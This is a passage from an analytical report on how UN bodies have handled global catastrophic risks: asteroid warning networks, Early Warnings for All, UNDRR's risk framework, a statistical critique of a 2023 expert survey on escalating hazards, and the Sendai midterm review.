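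A working group of the committee's scientific subcommittee met from 15 to 22 February 2013 to settle what to recommend. On the first day, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the delegates heard an early analysis of it before the meeting ended. The group already had detailed proposals by then, and space agencies had met in 2012 to discuss how the mission-planning group would operate. The meteor therefore did not produce the plan, though it surely helped to get politicians' attention.

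The working group's report, which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) publishes, made these recommendations:

- An International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) should link the institutions that already find and track asteroids, run a clearing house for their observations, and propose thresholds for warning governments. It should also build links with disaster agencies.
- A Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of national space agencies, should work out the options and timetable for a mission to deflect an asteroid.
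- Both should report every year, with the UN facilitating their work at "no cost to the regular budget".

The list did not include the astronauts' third proposal, the oversight body. SpaceNews reported at the time that the plan relied on coordinating telescope investments that countries had already made or begun.

The Planetary Society's *One More U.N. Step Forward on NEOs* (2013) records that the full space committee endorsed the recommendations in June. In December the General Assembly "welcomed with satisfaction" the recommendations, as the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects (2014) told the subcommittee two months later. This was a rather weak mandate, because the Assembly didn't instruct anyone to act. But the recommendations were unusually clear about who should do what.

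By February 2025, IAWN had 61 signatories from 28 countries, with NASA as coordinator. SMPAG had 19 members, with the European Space Agency as chair and UNOOSA as secretariat. The two had also agreed when to act. IAWN warns governments if an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. SMPAG starts considering missions at the same probability if the object is more than 50 metres across and, according to Kofler in *Near Earth Asteroids*, the impact would come within 50 years.

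No asteroid met these conditions until 2024 YR4. An asteroid survey run for NASA reported it on 27 December 2024, using a telescope in Chile. On 29 January 2025, after three centres had calculated the odds independently, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of an impact at 1.3 per cent. UNOOSA passed the warning, IAWN's first formal notification, to all UN member states.

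A week later, SMPAG decided it was too early to do more than watch the asteroid, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Its members had been meeting weekly since August to rehearse their response to a hypothetical asteroid.

IAWN had cautioned in its first notice that the odds might rise before they fell. They reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, then dropped as new observations narrowed the asteroid's possible path. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 26,000, and withdrew the warning. The asteroid still had a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, but astronomers ruled that out a year later with the James Webb Space Telescope, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

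The procedure worked well, since every government heard the same figure from the same source and nobody rushed into an expensive mission. But 2024 YR4, at about 60 metres across, was too small to cause a global catastrophe, though it could have devastated a city, with blast damage reaching perhaps 50 to 80 kilometres. The episode also didn't test the hardest part of the plan, which would be getting governments to pay for a deflection mission and agree on who should fly it.

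Much of the work would have happened without the UN, because NASA was already paying for searches and its scientists would have found the asteroid and calculated its path. The UN process added agreed thresholds, a single warning and a way to reach every government, including those without a space agency. These additions are modest but matter a great deal to countries that would otherwise learn about an impact from the news.

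National space agencies pay for nearly all of this, so the system depends heavily on NASA. Its funding is insecure in smaller ways too. Money for the coordinator of SMPAG's legal group ran out in August 2024, and the chair was still looking for more the following February. Even so, the system was still operating when it faced its first real case, more than a decade after the recommendations.

Links with disaster agencies, which the 2013 recommendations also called for, seem to have developed more slowly. IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* records that members planning their next joint exercise, for 2027, still wanted to involve emergency services "more fully". One suggestion was to start from an imaginary asteroid with a more than 10 per cent chance of impact, so that emergency services would have a reason to take part.

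### Early Warnings for All

Early Warnings for All began with Guterres's promise on 23 March 2022 that the UN would ensure early warning systems protected everyone on Earth "within five years" (quoted in WMO 2023). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, runs the initiative with UNDRR and other partners. The deadline is now the end of 2027.

The initiative had a head start because wider access to early warning was already a Sendai target, and states were reporting on it before Guterres spoke. WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) describes the status report on this target that WMO and UNDRR have published annually since 2022. The latest report appeared on 11 November 2026.

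In that report, 136 countries (70 per cent) said they had systems that warn of several kinds of hazard, 17 more than in March 2025. Eleven of the 17 were African, according to Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana*. Guterres put the money raised since 2022 at about 2 billion dollars, according to allAfrica, with around 160 countries receiving support. A smaller group of nearly 50 is taking an active part, and 31 have national roadmaps, according to ABC Color's *La mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026).

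A complete warning system needs knowledge of the risks, forecasting, a way to get warnings out, and people prepared to act on them. Only 64 of the 136 countries with a system have some capability in all four areas, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The head of UNDRR said the 2027 target was unlikely to be met, though Guterres was still urging countries to meet it.

UNDRR's "on track" verdict on the Sendai target can still be right, because the target is only a substantial increase by 2030, whereas Guterres promised to reach everyone by 2027. An advantage of his stricter promise is that it makes failure visible.

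A survey gives a better idea of what people experience, and it does not rely on governments to assess their own work. In the World Risk Poll of 2025, 80 per cent of those who had been through a disaster in the previous five years had received at least one warning. The share was 95 per cent in East Asia but 47 per cent in Central and Western Africa. Among those warned in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, fewer than half were able to act on the warning.

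In August 2026 a glacier collapsed in Nepal and sent a flood down the valley, killing more than 1,000 people. Monsoon flood warnings were in place, but the water came too fast for them to help. Rajendra Dawadi, a headmaster, evacuated 900 pupils after people further up the valley phoned, and he told Reuters that the school had received no official alert.

The status report gives a rise of 143 per cent since 2015, which implies that about 56 countries had a system that year. WMO put the share at half of all countries, or roughly 97, around the time of the initiative's launch. On these figures, about six countries a year acquired a system before the initiative and about nine a year afterwards. The faster pace suggests that the initiative helped, but some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and the definitions may not match exactly.

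The funding figures suggest the same conclusion, with similar doubts. WMO (2025) counts 5.7 billion dollars of funding for early warning since 2010. If that total includes the 2 billion raised from 2022 to 2025, annual funding rose from about 310 million dollars to about 500 million. Much of this work was under way before it was called Early Warnings for All.

Countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems reportedly have a death rate from disasters 6.1 times lower than countries with limited or moderate ones. Warnings cannot account for the whole difference, because countries with good systems also tend to be richer, with stronger buildings and better hospitals. Some of the successes in the 2026 report also owe little to the initiative. After a huge earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within 10 minutes and Japan evacuated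 about 1.9 million people, but both had been preparing for tsunamis for decades.

It is too soon to say whether the initiative will outlast its founder, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, a year before the deadline. In November he asked countries to make early warnings a permanent public service and to replace scattered projects with long-term support, which suggests that in many places warnings still depend on projects.

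### The Global Risk Assessment Framework

UNDRR's Global Risk Assessment Framework, or GRAF, was closer in subject to global catastrophic risk than either of the others, but much less successful. It grew out of a meeting of 115 experts in Geneva in November 2017. UNDRR already had a computer model of global disaster risk, but the model left out many of the hazards the Sendai Framework covers. The experts wanted something broader that would show how different risks affect one another and be useful to everyone from city officials to investors.

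UNDRR's *Global Risk Assessment Framework Concept Note* (2019) sets out the office's plan to design the framework by 2019, build it by 2023, and then put it to wide use until 2029. An expert group would guide the work, and UNDRR would provide the secretariat. In the note, UNDRR cites its general duty to support the Sendai Framework, but attributes the specific request for this work to experts, not member states.

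None of the six objectives included a number. UNDRR wanted to improve understanding of complex risk, give decision-makers better tools and mobilise finance. It also hoped to foster "inclusive, collaborative, and proactive behaviour based on systems thinking". These are reasonable hopes, but it is hard to see how anyone could have shown whether UNDRR had met them.

UNDRR launched GRAF at its Global Platform in May 2019. GEM (2019), an earthquake-modelling foundation whose experts took part, called the event a "big boost" to risk management. The next spring, in *Shifting the paradigm*, Gordon and Williams (2020) presented GRAF as part of a change in how the world should think about risk, an argument that the COVID-19 pandemic was then supporting.

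The pandemic also led to a redesign of GRAF. By August 2021, UNDRR had a new approach with "concrete deliverables" and more emphasis on work in countries, starting with Costa Rica, Eswatini and Pakistan, according to GEM's *UNDRR GRAF* (2021). UNDRR's *Global Risk Assessment Framework (GRAF)* describes the new version as "country-driven" and lists the United States and Germany as co-financers. It says the office's risk analysis unit, under Kirsch-Wood, is responsible for the work.

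UNDRR did do some of the work. An early version of its *Global risk analysis and reporting*, from about 2022, names GRAF as an example of the office's initiatives and lists many activities. UNDRR had built the Risk Information Exchange, an online collection of risk data from many sources. That year it had also run training or similar work in seven countries, including Costa Rica, and helped write the risk chapters of humanitarian plans for South Sudan, Sudan, Somalia and Niger. It planned studies of systemic risk in four countries, including Eswatini.

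A later version of UNDRR's *Global risk analysis and reporting*, from about October 2025, does not mention GRAF, although under the original plan GRAF should have been two years into its final and largest phase. The office still assesses risk, trains officials and maintains a data hub, but under other headings. It is unclear whether UNDRR formally closed GRAF or just stopped using the name. Kamal Kishore replaced Mami Mizutori as head of the office during those years. That may be why the name disappeared, since new leaders often drop their predecessors' labels, but this is only a guess.

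UNDRR absorbed some of GRAF's tools and methods into its ordinary work. The 2022 list includes a planned "briefing note on hazard escalation and existential risk", which became the 2023 joint study. But the framework UNDRR announced in 2019, a shared worldwide system for assessing every kind of risk at every scale, does not seem to exist. The launch therefore made GRAF look more successful than it was, though a search for its name in 2025 would have missed the work that survived.

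### What the successes had

| Step | Asteroid bodies | Early Warnings for All | GRAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output | Warnings, exercises | Status reports, national roadmaps | Data tools, training, country analysis |
| Mandate | UN recommendations, 2013 | Sendai target, 2015 | Request from experts |
| Responsible unit | NASA, ESA and UNOOSA | WMO, UNDRR and partners | UNDRR's risk analysis unit |
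| Money | National space agencies | About 2 billion dollars since 2022 | US and German support |
| Reported indicator | Impact odds, with agreed thresholds | Countries with systems, yearly | Not shown |
| Change in practice | Shared procedure, used in 2025 | More countries with systems | Some local use, lasting effect unclear |

The asteroid bodies and Early Warnings for All have definite jobs. An astronomer knows when to send a warning, and a minister can find out whether the country is among the 136. UNDRR intended GRAF to improve how people everywhere understood risk. There was always more to do towards that aim, and no clear point at which GRAF had failed.

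The other two also rely on institutions that have their own reasons to do the work. NASA tracks asteroids and weather services forecast storms whatever the UN does, and the UN mostly connects them and helps the countries that lag behind. GRAF also drew on outside experts, but it depended on UNDRR to coordinate them, and no other body was obliged to continue if the office lost interest or its donors left. Having institutions that would do the work anyway probably matters more than the amount of UN money, since the asteroid bodies have lasted for years without any from the regular budget.

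Governments also had a larger stake in the successes. They had endorsed the asteroid recommendations and agreed to the early warning target, and they kept receiving regular reports on both. If those reports stopped, some delegate would probably ask why. GRAF, by contrast, began with a request from experts, and UNDRR seems to have been able to redesign it and later drop the name without much public explanation.

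Three cases are too few to prove which of these differences was decisive, and the comparison is a little unfair to GRAF. Countries can cooperate unusually easily on asteroids, because astronomers in different countries can check the same calculation and no government is to blame for the danger. Early warning is popular and builds on services most countries already have. GRAF dealt with how disasters spread through whole societies, and experts still disagree about what to measure in that field. It had no equivalent of the 1 per cent threshold for asteroids, and one would have been very hard to devise.

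## Which hazards did the 2023 joint study single out, and how sound is its method?

*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, the briefing note that UNDRR planned in 2022, appeared on 14 September 2023. In it, Stauffer and colleagues singled out ten of the 302 hazards on the UNDRR and ISC reference list as capable of growing into a global or existential catastrophe. They also named two forces that the list left out, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI).

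The ten hazards are a reasonable starting point for discussion but a poor guide to which dangers matter most. They come from an expert vote on what is possible, and the counting rule favours hazards that few people voted on.

### How the study was made

Seven people wrote the study: two from the Simon Institute, two from CSER, and one each from UNDRR, the ISC and University College London. They used a literature review, a survey and two consultations.

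The literature review covered publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk. This kept the task manageable but meant that the review mostly reflected the small field that uses those terms.

Stauffer and colleagues surveyed specialists in all eight of the list's hazard types, contacting them through expert groups linked to UNDRR, and asked which hazards might escalate into a global catastrophe, and how. They used 254 of the responses, but don't say how many they received or why they excluded the others. The respondents came from several sectors and most parts of the world, though only about 1 per cent were from the Middle East and North Africa.

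At the first online consultation, on 9 September 2022, experts could challenge the approach before the survey went out, which is good practice. At the second, on 17 March 2023, they commented on the results. The study acknowledges 21 experts and three reviewers by name but does not record any objections they raised.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which paid for the literature review and the survey, says in its account of this period that it took "a leading role in championing" the idea that disaster work should cover risks from AI and biotechnology. It therefore had an interest in one of the study's findings, that AI was missing from the hazard list. This does not mean that it influenced the answers, and officials from UNDRR and the ISC were co-authors. Publishing the questionnaire and the votes would be the best protection against suspicion of influence, but the study includes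 neither.

### The ten hazards

The order of the ten has no significance.

| Hazard | Type | How it might escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Geological | Particles reflect sunlight, the surface cools and harvests fail |
| Deadly pandemics | Biological | Natural or engineered germs overwhelm health care and disrupt economies |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Biological | Treatments stop working, so outbreaks become epidemics more easily |
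| Harmful algal blooms | Biological | Algae kill fish and poison seafood |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Technological | Smoke blocks sunlight and causes worldwide famine |
| Radiation agents | Technological | Fallout or an accident contaminates large areas |
| Infrastructure disruption | Technological | Failures spread through communications, power and pipelines |
| Hazards of the Internet of things | Technological | Attacks on connected devices disrupt hospitals, banks and transport |
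| International armed conflict | Social | A war draws in more states and may turn nuclear |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Social | Pollution, lost forests and failed government feed further instability |

The case for nuclear winter is by far the strongest. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 5 billion people could die of hunger, more than six times the 10 per cent threshold. They also make a serious case for volcanoes. They put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at 1 in 6 per century, and cite estimates that the aftermath could cut the food intake of 1 billion to 2.9 billion people. No global fund exists specifically to prepare for such an eruption.

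Other entries describe harms well short of a global catastrophe. The passage on algal blooms ends with "a major environmental crisis", and the one on the Internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet) with "significant cybersecurity crises". Neither passage explains how hundreds of millions of people would die, or how governments everywhere would lose control.

Several of the ten hazards also overlap, so the list contains perhaps six or seven separate dangers. A nuclear explosion produces radiation, an attack on connected devices may disrupt infrastructure, and the study describes how an armed conflict could lead to nuclear winter.

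Four of the eight hazard types have no hazards on the list. These types cover weather and water, space, the environment and chemicals, and account for 118 of the 302 hazards. By contrast, two of the eight societal hazards made the list. This may reflect a difference in how dangerous the hazards are, but the counting rule could also have produced it.

### The two missing drivers

Respondents pointed out that climate change and AI were not on the list. Stauffer and colleagues suggest they were probably left out because each groups many hazards together or is still emerging. They treat climate change as an amplifier because it worsens extreme weather, disrupts food systems and makes pandemics more likely, leaving societies less able to deal with anything else. They call AI a "transformative process" that could make other hazards worse and might also be an existential risk itself.

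The original list deliberately left out climate change, because its rules excluded underlying drivers of that kind, along with complex and cascading hazards (geo.fyi, 2020). The respondents had therefore found a limit in the rules. This is a more serious problem than an oversight for anyone interested in global catastrophes, since most of them would involve several hazards and systems at once. The study offered its findings for the next update of the list.

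### What a unanimous vote is worth

Stauffer and colleagues chose the ten hazards by level of agreement, the share of voters who said a hazard had escalation potential. All 26 people who voted on international armed conflict said yes, so it scored 100 per cent. Flash floods scored 49 per cent, with 38 votes for and 39 against. The study excluded hazards with fewer than five responses.

The table of results lists the ten as the "most reported" hazards, but the ranking uses a different measure. More people answered yes for flash floods than for armed conflict, so a ranking by number of reports would have put flash floods higher.

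Agreement is the more sensible measure of the two, but it ignores how many people voted, so five votes out of five rank above 99 out of 100. A hazard with few voters also has a better chance of a perfect score. Suppose 90 per cent of experts believe a certain hazard can escalate. If five of them vote, the chance that all say yes is 59 per cent. With 26 voters it is about 6 per cent, and with 77, the number who voted on flash floods, it is close to zero.

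The Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for this. It gives the range of true agreement rates that are reasonably consistent with the votes, assuming the voters are a random sample of experts. When everyone votes yes, its lower end is n/(n + z²), where n is the number of votes and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For five votes, that is 5/(5 + 3.84), or about 57 per cent.

| Votes | Agreement | Lower end of the 95 per cent interval |
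|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 0 no (the minimum to qualify) | 100 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 26 yes, 0 no (armed conflict) | 100 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 20 yes, 2 no (invented example) | 91 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 38 yes, 39 no (flash floods) | 49 per cent | 38 per cent |

The evidence for armed conflict is therefore solid, at least as a record of what these experts thought. But a hazard with five votes out of five would have tied with it, even though five experts could easily all vote the same way when a third of their profession disagreed. That hazard would also have ranked above the invented hazard with 20 votes out of 22, which has better evidence. Ranking hazards by the lower end of the interval would have avoided this without extra work.

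Luck could have had a large effect on the results. If experts were evenly split on a hazard, five randomly chosen voters would all say yes one time in 32. At that rate, 302 hazards with five voters each would produce about nine unanimous results by chance. Many hazards surely had more voters, so the real number was probably smaller, but it is impossible to check because the study gives vote counts for only two hazards, and only one of those is among the ten.

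The respondents were not a random sample either, because they belonged to groups that already work with UNDRR and chose to reply. If people voted mainly on hazards in their own field, some may have exaggerated the importance of those hazards, while others may have known enough to be sceptical. The Wilson interval covers only random sampling error, so the real uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

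The vote on flash floods also raises a more basic doubt about whether respondents were all answering the same question. A flash flood is a local event, and it is very hard to see how one could kill 800 million people, yet 38 of the 77 voters said that it had escalation potential. Some may have been thinking of a long chain of consequences, but it seems likely that many took "escalation" to mean that a flood could turn out much worse than expected. If they did, no statistical correction would fix the inconsistency.

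### Algal blooms but no asteroids

Harmful algal blooms are the oddest of the ten hazards. The hazard list places them under fisheries and aquaculture, and UNDRR's *Harmful Algal Blooms* (2021) defines them by their harm to aquatic ecosystems, coastal resources and human health. They can ruin a fishery and poison people who eat shellfish. Stauffer and colleagues add that the blooms are becoming more frequent, severe and widespread, partly because of climate change and fertiliser in the water.

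Respondents may have read "escalation" loosely, since algal blooms do escalate in the ordinary sense of the word. It is also possible that few people voted, in which case a handful of marine specialists could have given the blooms a perfect score. Algal blooms are also listed first among the 88 biological hazards, under the code BI0001. If the questionnaire followed that order, more people would have reached them before giving up, which would have helped them pass the five-response minimum. These explanations are guesses, but the vote count would settle at least one of them.

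Asteroids were on the list but are not among the ten hazards the study singled out, although Stauffer and colleagues give an asteroid impact as their example of an event that might directly cause human extinction. The International Science Council's *International Asteroid Day* had also used the near-Earth object to preview the hazard profiles.

Most other lists of global catastrophes include asteroid and comet impacts. *What could go wrong?*, an online review of such lists on Existential Crunch, describes a 2023 article in which Sepasspour searched 31 books and seven reports for the most frequently mentioned risks. These were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but not algal blooms. The 2022 US act on global catastrophic risk named asteroid and comet impacts as examples, and RAND (2024) included them in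 the assessment that followed.

Asteroids may be absent from the top ten for several reasons. Only nine of the 302 hazards concern space, and perhaps fewer than five respondents felt qualified to vote on asteroids. One or two dissenting votes could also have kept them out. Some voters may have reasoned that an asteroid does not escalate, because its size is fixed before it arrives. But the same could be said of a volcanic eruption, and both do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight.

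The study presents its ten hazards as a basis for finding common features, not as an exhaustive list. That is a fair defence, but the executive summary goes further and advises focusing on "this minority of known hazards", which, if a government followed it literally, would mean paying more attention to algae than to asteroids.

### Possible is not the same as likely

Even a perfect survey of this kind would reveal little about likelihood, because experts can all agree that something could happen while thinking it extremely improbable. For example, two hazards might each be able to kill 800 million people, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so this century and the other with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Experts might agree unanimously that both could happen, but the expected toll is 800,000 deaths for the first and 800 for the second.

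The study advises that governments "must focus on hazards with the greatest escalation potential". This is a reasonable correction to ordinary risk assessments, which favour frequent events and may overlook the worst ones. But a finance ministry choosing between two projects would also want to know how likely each hazard is and how much protection the money would buy.

For its first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries how likely and how severe they thought each of 28 risks was, and combined the answers. Inaction on climate change came first. Large-scale war ranked 10th, a new pandemic 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th, and AI with other frontier technologies 17th. A "space-based event" came last. This result makes the absence of asteroids from the ten hazards seem less strange, though people who consider an event unlikely may still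 believe it could be catastrophic.

The UN survey also has weaknesses. It measured perceptions, and a score that combines likelihood with severity can rank a rare but terrible event below a common, milder one. It asked when each risk would significantly harm "a substantial portion of humanity", a much lower threshold than a global catastrophe. The survey does show that asking about more than possibility was feasible, though it does not replace the 2023 study.

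Whether experts can usefully estimate such small probabilities is disputed. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 6, with AI the largest contributor at about 1 in 10. Sundaram and Mani report criticism that these figures are subjective and neglect some of the evidence. They also report an argument Mani made with Cassidy in 2022, that a speculative number can lead governments to neglect a real danger. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes at 1 in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a huge eruption at 1 in 6.

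Those last two numbers, however, measure different things. Ord estimated the chance that a volcano destroys humanity's future, while Cassidy and Mani estimated the chance of a very large eruption. Most eruptions of that size would not destroy civilisation, so both figures could be roughly right. Defining the event carefully before asking about it would help avoid this confusion, which is therefore a weak argument for leaving probability out.

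### AI since the study

Stauffer and colleagues wrote about AI in early 2023, when chatbots had just become widely known. They cited OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Gato and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and worried most immediately about bias, false information and influence over vulnerable users. They also looked further ahead to AI-assisted cyberwarfare, engineered germs, autonomous weapons, and systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

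Experts have since divided the subject into more specific risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* lists AI in military decision-making. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' views. The experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 per cent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

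A 5 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome does not necessarily mean a 5 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity. But estimates like these can be compared, challenged and repeated a few years later, which makes them much more useful to a planner than the 2023 study's treatment of AI as one large driver with no likelihood attached.

### What the hazards have in common

Stauffer and colleagues hoped that governments could prepare for hazards nobody has thought of yet by looking for features that known hazards share. They listed ten such features and matched each with a weakness in how governments manage risk and a past disaster that exposed that weakness.

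| Shared feature | Governance problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Inadequate preparedness | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
| Global scope | Institutions with limited reach | COVID-19 |
| Severe, rapid cascades | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Irreversible shifts in society and the economy | Rigid systems | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
| Impacts that bypass response and recovery | Overwhelmed capacities | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
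| Loss of trust and cooperation | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Trouble managing uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Shared ownership between governments | Unclear responsibility | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Technological origins | Rules that lag behind technology | Bird flu research, 2011 |
| New hazards created by development | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl, 1986 |

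The examples illustrate familiar governance problems. During the Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the affected countries were slow to respond, and more than 11,000 people died. In the bird flu case, two research groups separately made strains of the H5N1 virus that spread more easily among mammals, and the debate over how to govern such work came afterwards.

The features themselves are less convincing. Few of them apply to all ten hazards. Volcanic eruptions do not have technological origins, nuclear weapons are no longer new, and neither grows exponentially the way an epidemic does. The study acknowledges that not all the hazards have technological origins, but still calls the features shared. At least two of the features, global scope and the ability to bypass response capacity, nearly repeat the definition of a global catastrophe, so hazards chosen for their catastrophic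 potential are likely to have them anyway.

The study also had no comparison group. It didn't check how often each feature occurs among the other 292 hazards, so it can't show whether that feature distinguishes the dangerous ones. Uncertainty and disagreement about who is responsible, for instance, occur in nearly every disaster. All the examples also come from events far smaller than a global catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and there is little else to learn from, but a famine on several continents may involve different failures from those in New Orleans in 2005.

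### The recommendations

The study draws four lessons for researchers:

- Concentrate on the most critical threats, since measures against one may also work against others.
- Study large disasters such as Ebola and COVID-19 to learn how harm spreads.
- Build the features of escalating hazards into risk models.
- Look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could slow or stop a disaster as it grows.

And four for governments and international bodies:

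- Work nationally and internationally, across sectors and with private companies, and adapt as circumstances change.
- Correct the official idea of a "large-scale" disaster, which takes too little account of global catastrophes, and plan jointly for them.
- Write better standard procedures for the organisations responsible, so that they can act before a hazard escalates.
- Add measures against escalation to existing contingency plans, and test the plans regularly.

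Circuit breakers are the most promising of these ideas. The study gives no worked examples, but its account of volcanoes suggests one. Cooling after a huge eruption would damage harvests, and governments might then ban food exports to protect their own people, which would turn a shortage into a famine elsewhere. Nobody can stop the eruption, but a grain reserve or an agreement made in advance to keep exports moving might prevent the famine.

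The same measures would help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2018 method by Avin and colleagues that would make such overlaps easier to find. It divides each catastrophe into the critical system it damages, the way it spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Existential Crunch notes that when Avin and colleagues sorted a set of scenarios this way, they found the food system vulnerable to many of them. If so, planners can see the value of protecting food supplies without ranking the hazards or knowing their exact probabilities.

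The best reason to take the study seriously, despite its survey, is that it examines the steps that lead to a catastrophe, where officials may be able to act. Earlier classifications, especially those by philosophers, mostly described how a catastrophe would end. Stauffer and colleagues also used UNDRR's own hazard list and vocabulary, which made the subject easier for a disaster agency to discuss, and they said frankly that current systems for governing risk are "not fit for purpose" for worst cases.

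As a plan of work, though, the recommendations are thin. Unlike the UN's 2013 asteroid recommendations, they name no institution that should act first. They also include no deadlines or cost estimates. The 2023 study does make the awkward and important point that central parts of government should probably deal with these risks, so that they do not become an extra burden on disaster agencies.

After the study, UNDRR held two online meetings on its practical implications, one on research on 13 November and one on governance on 20 November (UNDRR, *Global Risk Dialogue*, 2023). Kirsch-Wood gave the keynote at the first, and Stauffer spoke at both. New speakers at the second included a disasters manager from NASA, a health attaché from the US mission in Geneva, and Barbara Carby, a former head of Jamaica's disaster office and one of the experts consulted for the study.

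### The companion review

Sundaram and Mani intended their review as a basic introduction to global catastrophic risks and how governments manage them. It was meant to inform the study but came out some 20 months after it. UNDRR and the ISC commissioned the review, though the Simon Institute probably paid for it, since the institute funded the study's literature review. The text mixes material from different years. For example, it gives membership of the treaty banning nuclear weapons as of November 2022 but also covers the asteroid scare of early 2025.

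The review's searches confirm that the field is small and geographically concentrated. Sundaram and Mani also searched a second database, Web of Science, and found 244 articles on "existential risk" and 76 on "global catastrophic risk". In the Scopus results, the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of publications, other European countries for 38.8 per cent, South and Southeast Asia for 3.6 per cent, South America for 3.4 per cent and Africa for 1.1 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because papers with authors in several countries count more than once.

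The searches covered only English-language work, which exaggerates the imbalance. According to the review, no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but its appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University as mainly dedicated to them. Still, the imbalance is large enough to matter for a UN office that serves every region, and it is not limited to this search. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) remark in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that there has been little research on the field itself, despite its growth over the past two decades.

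The longest part of the review concerns who is responsible for global catastrophic risks. Sundaram and Mani find that governance usually proceeds hazard by hazard, through treaties and agencies that were seldom designed for the worst case:

- **Biological weapons.** A treaty in force since 1975 bans them, but it has a small budget and no system for verifying compliance. In 2022, Russia used its complaints procedure for the first time, against Ukraine and the United States, and the UN Security Council rejected the proposed investigation, largely for lack of evidence.
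- **Pandemics.** The WHO can declare an international emergency and issue recommendations, but these are not binding. Its health regulations are binding, but nobody enforces them, and during COVID-19 most countries acted more or less independently.
- **Nuclear war.** Responsibility lies mainly with the governments and armed forces that have the weapons. The Security Council has enforced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but not the duty to disarm, which falls on its own five permanent members.
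- **AI.** Researchers have proposed at least seven kinds of international institution, from scientific panels to bodies that would enforce limits, but large gaps remain.

Sundaram and Mani cite a 2020 study by Kemp and Rhodes, which mapped the rules for global catastrophic risks and found that the drivers and vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe were governed less clearly than the hazards themselves. Kemp and Rhodes recommended policies that cover several risks at once, more study of extreme scenarios and more use of foresight at the UN.

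The UN's attention has also been very uneven. Existential Crunch describes Boyd and Wilson's search of the UN's digital library, published in 2020, in which nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of explicit mentions of existential risk. AI, engineered biology and supervolcanoes appeared rarely or not at all.

Sundaram and Mani think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible in a global catastrophe, because there are no modern cases to learn from. In smaller disasters, responsibility falls largely on individual states. Sundaram and Mani see no clear sign that even the better-developed rules for biological and nuclear threats account for a global catastrophe.

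## Did governments take up the concern in the Sendai review?

Governments mostly did not take up the concern. The midterm review of the Sendai Framework ended in New York in May 2023 with a declaration in which governments accepted that disaster risk is increasingly systemic and that new risks deserve more attention. UNDRR had warned them about "global catastrophic risk", but neither the first draft of the declaration nor the final text used the phrase. The first draft did name artificial intelligence as a source of danger, but that reference was removed during the negotiations.

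Seventy-five states, well under half of the UN's members, held national consultations for the review, and 25 UN bodies and 26 groups of other interested parties contributed. These figures come from UNDRR's summary of the findings, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints for students rehearsing a UN debate. UNDRR also had eight thematic studies to work from, including one on existential risk, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025).

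From all this, UNDRR wrote a long main report and a 20-page summary for the General Assembly. Governments then negotiated the declaration themselves, so it is much better evidence of what they accepted than anything UNDRR or its advisers wrote. In date order, the documents treated the subject like this:

| Document | Date (2023) | Who settled the wording | Existential or global catastrophic risk | AI |
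|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for governments | 31 January | UNDRR | "Global catastrophic risk" | A tool for handling data |
| ISC report, executive summary | 1 March | 17 experts | No | No |
| First draft of the declaration | 6 March | The drafters | No | A danger and a tool |
| Thematic study | 13 March | The Simon Institute | Existential risk | A danger |
| Main report | March | UNDRR | Existential risk | A danger |
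| Political declaration | 18 May | Member states | None reported | Warning dropped |
| Summary of the foresight panel | May | The organisers | No | "Technological risk" only |

### The study on existential risk

The Simon Institute wrote the thematic study at UNDRR's request. It runs to 61 pages, and its 15 authors included both of the institute's founders. Their argument, as UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) summarises it, goes roughly like this:

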